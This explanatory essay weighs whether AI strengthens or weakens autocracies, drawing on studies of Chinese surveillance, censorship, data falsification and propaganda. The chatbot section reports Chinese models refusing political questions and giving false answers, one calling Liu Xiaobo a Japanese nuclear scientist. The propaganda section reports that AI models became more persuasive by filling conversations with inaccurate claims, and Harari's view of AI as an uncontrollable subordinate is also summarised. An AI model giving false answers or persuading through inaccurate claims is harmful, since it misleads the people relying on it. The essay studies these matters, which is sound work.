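# Whether AI strengthens autocracies or undermines them

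## What autocrats need to control and what they need to know

An autocracy is a state whose people cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. Scholars disagree about how artificial intelligence (AI) affects such states. Steven Feldstein's *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021) argues that AI strengthens digital repression, the use of digital technology to watch, silence, mislead or punish a ruler's challengers. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) counters that AI feeds rulers' own errors back to them and makes their decisions worse.

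Each side of the debate focuses on a different part of an autocrat's job. An autocrat has to control people who might end the regime and know enough about the country to run it. These two tasks have interfered with each other since long before computers existed.

### Control

Autocrats face threats from popular revolt and from insiders in their own regime, and the insiders are usually more dangerous. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites a count by the political scientist Milan Svolik of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002, of whom 205 fell to coups. Popular revolt is rarer, but fear of it shapes what rulers do even in years without protests.

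Rulers depend on police officers to make arrests and clerks to count grain. The principal-agent problem is the risk that the people who carry out a ruler's orders shirk, misreport or turn on the ruler. Companies face the same problem with their managers, but a company can go to court, while an autocrat who loses power cannot punish the people who arranged it.

Egorov and Sonin put the difficulty into a small model. A ruler faces a challenge, which is weak with probability θ and strong otherwise, and depends on a lieutenant to tell which. The lieutenant always recognises a strong challenge and recognises a weak one with probability λ, so that λ measures competence. On seeing signs of a strong challenge, the lieutenant can stay loyal or can change sides for a bribe *b*, at the risk of a punishment *c* if the challenge turns out to be weak after all. Betrayal pays when

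*b* > *c*(1 − λ) × θ/(1 − θ)

The right-hand side shrinks as λ grows. Suppose weak and strong challenges are equally likely. A lieutenant who spots half of the weak ones needs a bribe worth at least half of *c* to betray the ruler, while one who spots nine in ten will do it for anything above a tenth of *c*. Competent lieutenants can tell when the ruler is in trouble, and therefore when treason is safe. A ruler who fears betrayal thus has a reason to appoint dull loyalists, but gets worse advice as a result.

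This has sometimes happened in China. Egorov and Sonin cite research by Bai and Zhou which found that the purges of the Cultural Revolution (1966–1976) fell on the most competent members of the elite. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim found that the Communist Party largely avoided this problem in the years after Mao Zedong by rotating and promoting officials within its ranks, but Shih, Adolph and Liu found that connections still mattered a great deal at the very top.

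### Knowledge

A ruler with obedient police still needs to know where the harvest has failed and how angry people are. A democratic government learns much of this from newspapers, opponents and elections, whether it wants to or not. An autocrat has shut down or distorted most of these sources, and people have good reason to be careful about what they say. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for saying in public what is safe rather than what one thinks. In December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceaușescu called a mass meeting to show how much support he had. Egorov and Sonin write that the video recording shows him genuinely surprised by the crowd's anger.

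The dictator's dilemma is that the more a ruler represses, the less the ruler can learn about what people think. Farrell (2023) explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that censorship keeps unhappy citizens from finding one another, but also makes the opinions that officials can observe more uniform. A minor protest may then grow into a general one before leaders see it coming, as in East Germany before the Berlin Wall fell. Some regimes try to censor people and still learn what they think, through petition systems and through opinion polls that only officials may read. Others tolerate a partly free press. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that autocracies with less oil have freer media, presumably because a ruler without oil money needs bureaucrats to perform and somebody to report on whether they do.

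Some writers use the term "dictator's dilemma" for the problem of how hard to repress without provoking a backlash. The mathematician Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, follows the economist Ronald Wintrobe and applies it to what a ruler hears from advisers. In Putkaradze's model, *v* is the gap between the country's actual course and the ruler's plan, and *e* is the part of that gap that the advisers hide. The ruler sees only *v* − *e*, and corrects only that. The model assumes that *e* never falls, because an adviser who suddenly told the truth would have to explain why the figures had got worse overnight. Control works well for some months, perhaps a year. Then the true gap widens over many years while the ruler still thinks the government is doing a reasonable job. Putkaradze matches the model to Soviet grain production between 1928 and 1940. The result depends a good deal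 on the assumption that *e* never falls, and the country is more stable in a version that relaxes it.

Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, looked for traces of such lying in real data. China's central government judges provincial leaders partly by the growth of their province's gross domestic product (GDP), and those same leaders supervise the bureaucrats who produce the GDP figures. Wallace compared these figures with electricity consumption, which moves with the real economy but attracts little political attention. For thirty provinces, from 2000 to 2009, he subtracted each year's growth in electricity consumption from the reported growth in GDP. He then tested whether the difference widened in years when a province changed its party secretary or governor, which is when good figures help a leader's career most.

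The gap between reported economic growth and growth in electricity consumption widened by about one percentage point when provincial leaders changed. The estimate hardly changed when Wallace controlled for industrial growth, income per head and the size of the service sector. Quarterly data, for which he had to use electricity production instead of consumption, gave estimates between 1.2 and 1.5 points, enough to make a province with middling growth of 10 per cent look like a top performer at 11.5. The evidence is not overwhelming, since the annual estimates are only about twice their standard errors. Real growth in activities that use little electricity could also produce this pattern, although the effect remained when Wallace tested services and construction, the most likely candidates. It is also unclear from the data whether departing leaders or their successors inflated the figures.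 Still, it is hard to see why honest statistics would vary with the timing of appointments.

At least some of China's leaders knew that official figures were unreliable. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, called GDP figures "man-made" in 2007, according to an American diplomatic cable that Wallace quotes. To follow the economy of Liaoning province, Li looked at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank loans. A ruler can thus get around doctored numbers by watching others that nobody has thought to doctor. This probably works only until officials' careers depend on the substitute numbers too. Around 2000, when Beijing was closing small coal mines, coal use was under-reported, and statisticians later had to correct the electricity data as a result.

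During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign of 1958 to 1962, local officials over-reported grain harvests to please their superiors. The central government believed the reports and took its normal percentage of the inflated totals for the cities. Together with the campaign's other policies, this caused a famine that killed about thirty million people.

This problem may get worse over time. In the formal model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026), a ruler who represses rivals faces fewer challenges but has more to lose from falling, because a successor will not dare to show mercy. The ruler therefore picks advisers for loyalty over competence. Worse advice leads to worse decisions, and the ruler, whose reputation is already bad, has no reason to stop repressing. The paper illustrates the model with examples such as Russia's entry into the First World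 War and its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These were chosen with hindsight because they were disasters, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't test it. Egorov suggested in Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023) that China kept interrupting this cycle while its presidents left after a decade, a custom that ended under Xi Jinping.

### How machine learning works

Most of the AI in this debate is machine learning, software that finds patterns in data and uses them to predict or classify new cases. Farrell calls it applied statistics rather than magic.

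To build a system that finds forbidden posts on a social network, developers start with training data, such as a million old posts that human censors have marked as allowed or forbidden. They set an objective, a score for the software to improve, such as how often its answers match the censors' marks. The software repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers until the score stops rising. For each new post, it then produces a prediction, for example a probability of 0.8 that a censor would have forbidden it. Somebody has to choose a threshold for acting on the prediction. The platform might delete every post with a probability above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to a human.

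The threshold matters especially because real opponents are few. If a hundred people in a city of a million were planning a protest, a system that caught ninety of them and wrongly flagged one per cent of everybody else would give the police about 10,000 names. More than 99 per cent of the people named would not be organisers. A higher threshold would shorten the list but miss more of the organisers.

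The software learns to imitate how censors marked past posts. Posts that would have frightened the ruler but that nobody dared to write are missing from its training data. To discover their errors, the developers need feedback, meaning information about the results of a decision that allows someone to correct it. A user who loses a harmless post and is afraid to complain provides none. Chatbots differ in scale and in what they can do, but they are also trained on data with an objective, usually to predict the next word of a text, and what is missing from the text can be missing from their answers.

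### From liberation to tyranny and halfway back

In the early 2010s many people expected digital technology to weaken autocrats. Protesters in Tunisia and Egypt had organised on Facebook and Twitter, and censors seemed too slow to contain social media. By the end of the decade opinion had shifted, and few people did more to shift it than the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people, while dictatorships concentrate them in one place. Harari argues that concentration was a handicap in the twentieth century because nobody at the centre could process so much information fast enough, and the Soviet economy fell behind the American one. But machine learning works better with more data. A government that ignores privacy and puts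 a billion people's records in one database will get better algorithms than one that protects privacy, so concentration might become the "decisive advantage" of authoritarian regimes. Harari also thought AI would "probably always obey its human masters, and never rebel".

Harari's argument is about how much information the centre has. He said much less about whether that information would be true, although his essay includes a case where it was false. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer with the words "Good morning!" in Arabic. Facebook's translation software rendered the greeting as "Hurt them", and Israeli security forces arrested him, then released him when they realised the mistake.

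Farrell has said his own reason for writing the 2022 article with Newman and Wallace was that this essay annoyed him. He calls Harari "usefully wrong" and assigns the essay to students because it contains so many common misperceptions.

Harari has since partly changed his view. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation with Gardels about his book *Nexus* (2024), he called the idea that AI favours dictatorship "one prominent hypothesis", but argued that an AI at the centre will still make mistakes and a dictatorship has no mechanism for correcting them. Farrell and colleagues had raised a similar objection.

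Harari has reversed his position on obedience. He told Gardels that dozens of Roman emperors fell to their own subordinates or became their puppets, and that an autocrat who brings AI into government takes on a subordinate nobody knows how to control. This is the principal-agent problem with software as the agent. SuperSummary's study guide to *Nexus* quotes the book's description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". The argument is conjecture by analogy, and Roman generals' reasons for wanting the throne may not apply to software.

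Harari still fears AI surveillance. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he recalled that Ceaușescu's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers and still could not watch everyone all the time. He said a future Ceaușescu would have cameras, smartphones and AI to do the watching, and he still thought that AI might make Soviet-style centralisation superior. So he now thinks AI can help autocrats control their citizens while exposing them to uncorrected errors and to the AI itself.

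### Power, performance and reversibility

Writers on AI and autocracy often answer one of three questions and assume they have answered all of them. The questions are whether the ruler will stay in power, whether the ruler will govern well, and whether anyone can still undo the rule.

Mao's catastrophic rule during the Great Leap Forward nearly ended his pre-eminence, but he stayed in power until he died in 1976. Other rulers have also survived governing badly. Egorov and Sonin note that countries that keep the same leader for decades account for a disproportionate share of the world's growth failures. An autocrat with enough oil can stay in power despite being out of touch. Proving that AI leads rulers into bad decisions therefore wouldn't prove that it brings them down.

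An autocracy can survive the fall of its ruler. More often than not, a new authoritarian leader takes power by overthrowing the previous one, and inherits the police files and cameras. Scholars use the term "entrenchment" for a ruler's or regime's power becoming harder to remove over time. A long reign is poor evidence of entrenchment, since a ruler can last thirty years on luck and oil money while the army or a mass movement remains able to end the regime. An autocracy would become hard to reverse if such groups lost that ability, which could happen early in a reign or under a ruler who governs badly.

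## The case that AI strengthens autocracies

### Fewer agents, bigger crowds

Soldiers, police officers or a large enough crowd can end an autocracy. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, Feldstein (2019), a former US State Department official turned professor of public affairs, argues that AI helps a ruler against all three. Feldstein begins with the cost of ordinary repression. Watching and intimidating opponents across a whole country takes a great many officers and informers, and the expense tends to grow. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had informers equal to about 1 per cent of the population. Relying on such people also worsens the principal-agent problem, since they may turn on the ruler.

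AI should ease both difficulties. If software does much of the watching, the ruler needs fewer agents and has fewer to fear. Software can also watch far more people than officers could. People who know that algorithms are scanning their messages have a strong reason to conform, so the ruler can often do without violence.

Feldstein adds that coups accounted for 48.6 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988 but only 13 per cent between 1989 and 2017, when the most common causes were popular revolt and electoral defeat. (Svolik's count, which gave coups a much larger share, covers mostly Cold War years.) Feldstein concludes that autocrats should now worry more about revolts and elections than about coups, and that AI helps most against the first two. The decline in coups would raise revolts' share of exits even if revolts had become no more common. But a ruler deciding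 how to divide a security budget has good reason to consider each threat's share.

The same figures weaken another part of the argument. If soldiers now seldom overthrow rulers, a ruler gains less by replacing soldiers with software. But loyalty still matters during a revolt, because a crowd is much more likely to succeed when the police stand aside.

In one of Feldstein's scenarios, a ruling party short of money faces scattered protests. It uses software to search social media and private messages for likely organisers, and the police arrest a few of them. Officers then use phones and cameras to see where crowds are forming, so that they can break up a rally while it is still small. Another scenario concerns elections, which matter most in hybrid regimes, where governments hold contested elections but tilt them in their own favour and restrict their critics. The government in this scenario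 uses AI to forge videos of its challengers and to send voters personalised disinformation.

Feldstein's real example is Xinjiang, a region in western China where the authorities are believed to have put a million or more Muslims, mostly Uyghurs, in camps. A policing system there combines camera footage, phone identifiers, checkpoint records and bank and health data, and flags people the police may then detain. But Xinjiang doesn't fit well with the claim that AI makes repression cheap. The regional authorities reportedly budgeted $27 million for security projects in all of 2015 and over $1 billion for the first three months of 2017, and tens of thousands of officers staffed police stations every few hundred feet in some districts. Feldstein says a comparable system without AI would have cost far more, which is plausible, but he gives no estimate. AI probably made a very expensive campaign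 more thorough, but it is hard to tell whether it saved any money.

Feldstein's 2021 book, *The Rise of Digital Repression*, looks at Thailand, the Philippines and Ethiopia, which are less extreme cases. It attributes governments' digital strategies to the existing level of repression, political leadership, state capacity and technological development. In a review of the book, the political scientist Rød lists its five techniques as surveillance, censorship, social manipulation and disinformation, internet shutdowns, and the targeted persecution of online users. Some of these hardly need AI. For example, a government can shut down the internet by giving orders to a few telephone companies.

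Feldstein found that the Thai government leaves most citizens alone but is harsh with a small group it sees as a threat. It also has a lot of human help. Royalist groups post the profiles of alleged critics of the monarchy on Facebook, and the government has reportedly trained more than 100,000 students as "cyber scouts".

In an extract printed by Princeton Alumni Weekly, Feldstein denies that technology has "fully upended the balance between citizen and government". He expects a continuing struggle in which many other factors matter, and complains that quantitative data are scarce.

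### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Beraja, Kao and two colleagues studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest in China and whether police demand for it helps the companies that make it. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition firms, and found about 28,000 by police forces and other public security bodies. To measure innovation, they counted the new software these firms registered with the government.

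Police forces bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, the level of government below a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), its AI purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This makes it hard to tell whether the AI works. The places with the most AI often have the most unrest, so a simple comparison between places could make effective software look useless.

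The economists got round this with the weather, which affects whether people protest but which no police chief controls. They gave an algorithm 18 weather variables, such as rain, thunder and visibility, and had it pick the combinations that best predicted unrest. Weather alone predicted little. It mattered mainly on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China, presumably because people then already had something to protest about. The economists then estimated, in simplified form,

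Unrest = *β*₁ × AI + *β*₂ × Weather + *β*₃ × (Weather × AI) + controls

AI measures how much AI the police had bought by the end of the previous quarter, and Weather measures how much the weather favours protest. The controls remove lasting differences between prefectures and changes that affect the whole country at once. If AI suppresses unrest, *β*₃ should be negative, because the same protest-friendly weather would produce less unrest where the police have more AI.

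The estimated effect of protest-friendly weather (*β*₂) was about 0.92, and each additional standard deviation of police AI changed it by about −0.23 (*β*₃), a reduction of a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut the effect by at least half, while cameras without the software had no detectable effect.

Beraja and colleagues ran a placebo test to check whether prefectures that buy a lot of AI simply have better governments. They repeated the analysis with AI bought by hospitals, schools, state banks and other bodies outside public security. If good government were the explanation, these purchases should have dampened unrest too. The estimate was about a fifth the size of the one for public-security AI and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

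The main result is only suggestive, since it is significant at the 10 per cent level in its basic form and at the 5 per cent level with the full set of controls. It also concerns how strongly unrest responds to a trigger. In a quarter with average weather, one standard deviation more AI lowered unrest by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Facial recognition seems to have weakened the response to triggers without making prefectures much quieter in ordinary times.

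The paper also has some of the best evidence for Feldstein's claim about agents. Police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

In the other half of the study, Beraja and colleagues looked at firms that won their first police contract from a prefecture with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. The increase included products for shops and other commercial customers, and the firms became more likely to export. Besides money, a contract can give a firm access to police data, which it can use to train software for other buyers. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system covering at least 30 million people.

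The economists infer a cycle from this. Unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI dampens unrest, and the purchases pay for better AI, which strengthens the regime further. Economists have usually expected autocracy to stifle innovation, because inventors fear the ruler will seize what they build and rulers fear inventions could weaken their power. Innovation and autocratic rule would instead support each other in an "AI-tocracy".

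But Beraja and colleagues tested the two halves of the cycle separately. They did not test whether the new software suppressed unrest better than the old once police used it. Their evidence covers one technology and mostly local disputes, which are far from a movement that could remove the Communist Party, and it has no bearing on coups. It ends by 2020, before modern chatbots. In a footnote, they deny that China's political stability is "primarily achieved through AI technology (yet)" and claim only that AI supplies one component of the state's power to coerce.

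### Censorship before publication

Censorship acts earlier than facial recognition, by affecting what people read and whether they can find one another. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. A user of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent a colleague a joke about immortality. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that the message appeared on the user's computer, vanished from his phone and never reached the colleague.

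Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, sees this as part of a broader shift from deleting posts to blocking them before anyone reads them. In the early years of the Chinese internet, human reviewers did most of the censoring, but they could not keep up with a billion users. Software now scans text, pictures and video first and passes unclear cases to people. Human reviewers are still necessary because users keep inventing puns and code words and because, some researchers argue, censorship leaves the software too few examples to learn from.

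In *The party's AI*, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) describe the same division of labour. Their report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) was funded by the Human Rights Foundation and draws on more than a hundred job advertisements for censors. They expect the remaining need for human reviewers to shrink.

Censorship has also become a business in China. Chinese law makes companies responsible for policing what their users post, so every small platform needs a way to comply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship systems for themselves and now sell them to others. As with facial recognition, the state creates the demand, and private firms compete to make the tools cheaper and better.

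Ryan and colleagues report that AI is also spreading through China's police forces, courts and prisons. The government is encouraging courts to let software recommend judgments and sentences. It is also paying for language models that can monitor speech in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, since these markets are too small to interest commercial developers. Much of this evidence comes from procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements, which show what officials want and buy more reliably than how well the technology works.

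Law cites a Taiwanese research institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan, about $198 billion, on "stability maintenance" in 2019, more than its official military budget. It is unclear whether AI has reduced that spending since then.

### Chatbots

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so a censor has no published post to delete. China's government has made companies responsible for controlling their chatbots' answers. Rules in force since August 2023 require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and companies must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public.

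Ryan and colleagues describe a national standard, issued in 2025, that sets numerical limits for these duties. Developers must exclude any source of training data if more than 5 per cent of its material is illegal or "undesirable". In tests, the chatbot must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and may decline fewer than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Without the second limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused every question. A companion set of test questions classifies "How to plan a peaceful demonstration?" as a violation of socialist values.

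In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models from 2023 and 2025, asking each question in a hundred separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. Refusal rates for the American models ranged from zero to 2.8 per cent.

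Some answers were worse than refusals, which at least let a user know that something is missing. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons, and a user who has never heard of Liu may well believe it.

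The Chinese internet is heavily censored, so the models might have refused because their training data lacked information. To test this, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Refusals fell somewhat, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on thirty less sensitive topics, so a general lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before the 2023 rules took effect, although its academic origins might also explain its openness. Pan and Xu say their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals, but it very likely contributed, given what it demands.

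Ryan and colleagues found a similar pattern with images. They showed models 200 images, including photographs of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and Chinese models refused more often or left out the sensitive details. ChatGPT also showed signs of withholding information, while Google's Gemini was the most open.

Censored chatbots could give a ruler more control than a censored social network does. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, tells the political scientist Truex that today's few leading models resemble the few television channels of the age before cable. When millions of people get their answers from a handful of companies, a government only has to supervise those companies. China blocks ChatGPT, and most of its people will use a domestic model instead. Censorship can also remove useful information.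 Jennifer Pan told Truex that when a conversation about visiting the Great Wall reached Mao Zedong, DeepSeek deleted all of it, including the ticket prices and opening times. But she and Roberts think Chinese models do very well at most work unrelated to politics.

### Propaganda

AI can also write propaganda at almost no cost. Farrell and colleagues object that this will achieve little, because people's deep beliefs are hard to shift. They wrote in 2022, when there was little evidence on what a persuasive chatbot could do, but there is now a good deal.

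Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk about politics with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained.

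Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. This suggests that the personalised disinformation in Feldstein's election scenario would be little more dangerous than the ordinary kind. Filling the conversation with factual claims, true or not, worked much better. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, though that would probably not deter a propagandist.

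AI can also be more persuasive than the people a government might otherwise employ. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

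These results answer only part of the objection. Participants discussed British policy questions, on which many people do not have firm views. Nobody tested whether a chatbot could make people trust a ruler they feared or disliked. Participants also had no reason to think the chatbot worked for their government, a possibility that people in an autocracy would have to consider.

Pan, in the interview with Truex, doubts that such effects will hold outside experiments. Study participants focus on one source for several minutes. In an election, all the parties would use the same tools, and voters would have no more attention to give than before. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will swing elections where parties compete freely, but it applies less to an autocracy, where the ruler can keep rival parties and foreign chatbots away from most people. Pan accepts that if people come to rely on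 a few models for their knowledge of the world, whoever controls those models will have "a lot of sway".

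## The case that AI misleads autocrats

A ruler who can watch citizens and censor chatbots still has to decide how to respond to a new disease or a failing bank. In *Spirals of Delusion*, Farrell and colleagues argue that machine learning will make such decisions worse, and that leaders will find it hard to notice.

### The spiral

In this argument, governments correct themselves through feedback. They try a policy, find out whether it worked and adjust. Feedback from voters and opposition parties is often poor, since voters blame governments for things nobody could have prevented and opponents exaggerate, but autocrats get little of even that. Machine learning looks like a substitute, a way for rulers to learn what people want without letting them vote or argue in public.

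But somebody has to choose the software's data and objective, and in an autocracy that choice will follow the leaders' beliefs. Suppose the leaders regard an ethnic minority as disloyal. The police have already arrested many of its members, so software that learns from arrest records will rate other members as likely dissidents. The police watch and arrest more of them, and the new arrests go into the next round of training data. The leaders then see figures that confirm what they already believed.

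Democracies have this problem too. Amazon tried out recruitment software that learned from human recruiters' ratings of old CVs, and it discriminated against women. Farrell and colleagues think the difference is that people harmed by biased software in a democracy can protest and seek redress with some chance of success. In an autocracy they mostly keep quiet, and the officials who could raise the matter often share the prejudice.

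There is good evidence that censorship gets into software through its data. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared two sets of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. One set came from Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and the other from Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets linked democracy, freedom and collective action with very different adjectives. Software built on the Baidu embeddings starts out with that set's associations, whatever its developers intend.

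Farrell and colleagues also expect rulers to lose information if software removes online complaints immediately. They mention a 2013 study's speculation that China was slow to delete such complaints because the leadership found them useful. This part of the argument seems overstated, since a platform can hide a post from the public and still show a copy to officials, so rulers permanently lose only the complaints that people stop writing.

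Propaganda could do similar damage. A government that floods social media with disinformation makes it harder for its opponents to unite, but also harder for its own analysts to tell what people believe. The analysts could filter out the government's fake accounts if they had a list of them, but a provincial propaganda office might not share its list.

The article's main Chinese example is Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a victory for big data and AI. Some officials had met their targets by moving people from village homes into city apartments, where some fell back into poverty. Xi later expressed concern about "uniform quantitative targets". These officials gamed their targets, as officials had done with GDP, but there is no sign that an algorithm made the problem worse, and Xi did find out about it.

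The early response to COVID-19 is a more worrying case. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases, partly so that Beijing would hear of outbreaks quickly. But when COVID-19 broke out in Wuhan in late 2019, local authorities didn't enter the cases in the system. They punished the doctor who raised the alarm and kept announcing "no new cases" until some local political meetings were over. The system didn't use machine learning either, though, and neither example shows software reinforcing its own errors. Farrell wrote in 2023 that the article's bold statements are better described as "plausibility claims".

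### When errors grow

An invented example shows what the spiral requires. Districts A and B have equal numbers of dissidents, but by chance 60 per cent of last year's arrests took place in A. The police use past arrests to decide where to look for dissidents this year. Because the districts are the same, each one's share of new arrests equals its share of police attention.

If the police divide their attention in proportion to past arrests, district A gets 60 per cent of the attention and produces 60 per cent of the arrests every year. The error persists without growing, and after ten years, ten years of data seem to confirm it. The error grows only if the police concentrate more than proportionally on the district with more arrests, for example by dividing their attention according to the square of each district's share. A then gets 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 per cent. The error fades if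 they divide their attention more evenly than past arrests are divided, for example according to the square root of each share.

| Police attention in proportion to | A's share at the start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of each share | 60% | 55% | 53% | 51% |
| Each share | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Square of each share | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% |

Many police forces probably concentrate their searches too much. A force that can search only one district and picks the one with the higher score goes from 60 to 100 per cent in a single step.

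The police could correct this fairly easily by sending some patrols to places chosen at random and comparing what they find, which requires neither a free press nor independent courts. But an official would have to suspect that the numbers are wrong and have something to gain by saying so. China's growth figures suggest that such officials are sometimes hard to find.

### What people don't post

The political scientist Eddie Yang has done the most to test this kind of argument, which he reached independently of Farrell's group. In his version, which he calls the authoritarian data problem, repression removes information needed to train AI for repression from the data, because people who fear punishment avoid writing what a censor would want the software to recognise.

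According to Farrell, whose account of the experiment is fuller than Yang's own short summaries, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter. He scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used for that purpose. In *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, Yang (2023) reports that the AI was worse at censoring where there had been more censorship before, and that the drop was larger during crises. In a crisis, people start to write what they really think, so the software has to judge complaints unlike those in its training data just when the ruler most needs it to work. Adding more Chinese posts to the training data hardly helped, since these came from the same cautious public.

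Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter helped, though accounts differ on how much. Farrell says that accuracy improved significantly. Law writes that foreign data does not make up for what censorship removes, partly because people in China use puns and code words that are rare on Western platforms. Yang's later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, says only that the free world "can help boost AI's ability to censor". The most likely reading seems to be that foreign posts close part of the gap, which would be compatible with all three accounts, but Yang's summaries give no figure for how much. Law still advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly so that censors cannot collect their code words.

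*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that the same dependence on foreign data gives autocracies an advantage. Their developers can train repressive software on the open discussions of democracies, while developers in democracies train on text shaped by censors and propagandists. According to *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (Yang, 2024), Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, compared with about 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, and ChatGPT praised Mao more warmly when asked in Chinese than in English. A summary on the *Journal of Democracy*'s page for Margaret E. Roberts says that autocracies "have the advantage".

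Yang's experiment suggests that censorship software will miss dissent in a crisis, but it doesn't show a ruler making a worse decision because of AI. It is also a few years old. Current language models are trained on enormous amounts of text and can follow a written description of what to look for, so they need far fewer examples of forbidden posts. China limits "undesirable" training material for public chatbots, but a model that only censors use could presumably be trained on anything. Yang argued in 2024 that better algorithms, more computing power and more data would not be enough to solve the problem. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with current models to find out whether he was right.

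Censored models can also hinder office work. Roberts told Truex that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it refused some questions and got others wrong. A ministry would have the same difficulty unless the developers gave it an unrestricted version.

### Ten threats in a million

Software also makes mistakes when nobody has falsified its data. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) focuses on the threshold at which the police act on a prediction. If the threshold is low, the police target innocent people, who resent it, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. The paper calls this choice the calibration dilemma and argues that no improvement in AI will remove it.

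Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a population of a million with only ten real threats. Software that is 99 per cent accurate would flag about 10,000 innocent people, a thousand for each real threat. They write that more processing power cannot change this arithmetic, and conclude that the police must either ignore most of the alerts or waste their time and alienate the public.

A second check can change it, however. If the police retest everyone on the list with an equally accurate test that is independent of the first, about 100 innocent people remain. After a third such test about one remains, and each real threat still has a 97 per cent chance of being on the list. Doctors screen for rare diseases in much the same way, with a cheap test for everybody and a better one for those who test positive.

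Real checks are rarely independent. If the software flagged a man because his phone was often near a dissident's, a second program that reads the same phone records will probably flag him again. An officer who has seen the first result and would be blamed for letting a dissident go may also flag him. If, for such reasons, half of the innocent people still on the list fail each further check, 2,500 of them will remain after the third check.

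Even so, a large police state can handle 10,000 names. East Germany had about 10,000 informers per million people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for sorting leads before humans review them and for identifying people the police already suspect. Sorting leads is the first stage of the procedure just described. Their claim holds best for a regime that lets software make the final decision.

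Better software does less to address two of their other concerns. The first is that once the police rely on certain words or movements to identify opponents, those opponents change their slang and leave their phones at home. This is a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The second is that the people who run the system have their own interests. Local officials may hide alerts when Beijing wants stability and inflate them when it wants vigilance, while the firms that sell the software overstate how reliable it is.

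In 2022, depositors in Henan province who had lost access to their savings planned to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly stopped them by turning their COVID health codes red. This misuse of the system did not involve a prediction. Automation may let a ruler depend on fewer agents, but it gives those who remain a more powerful tool to misuse.

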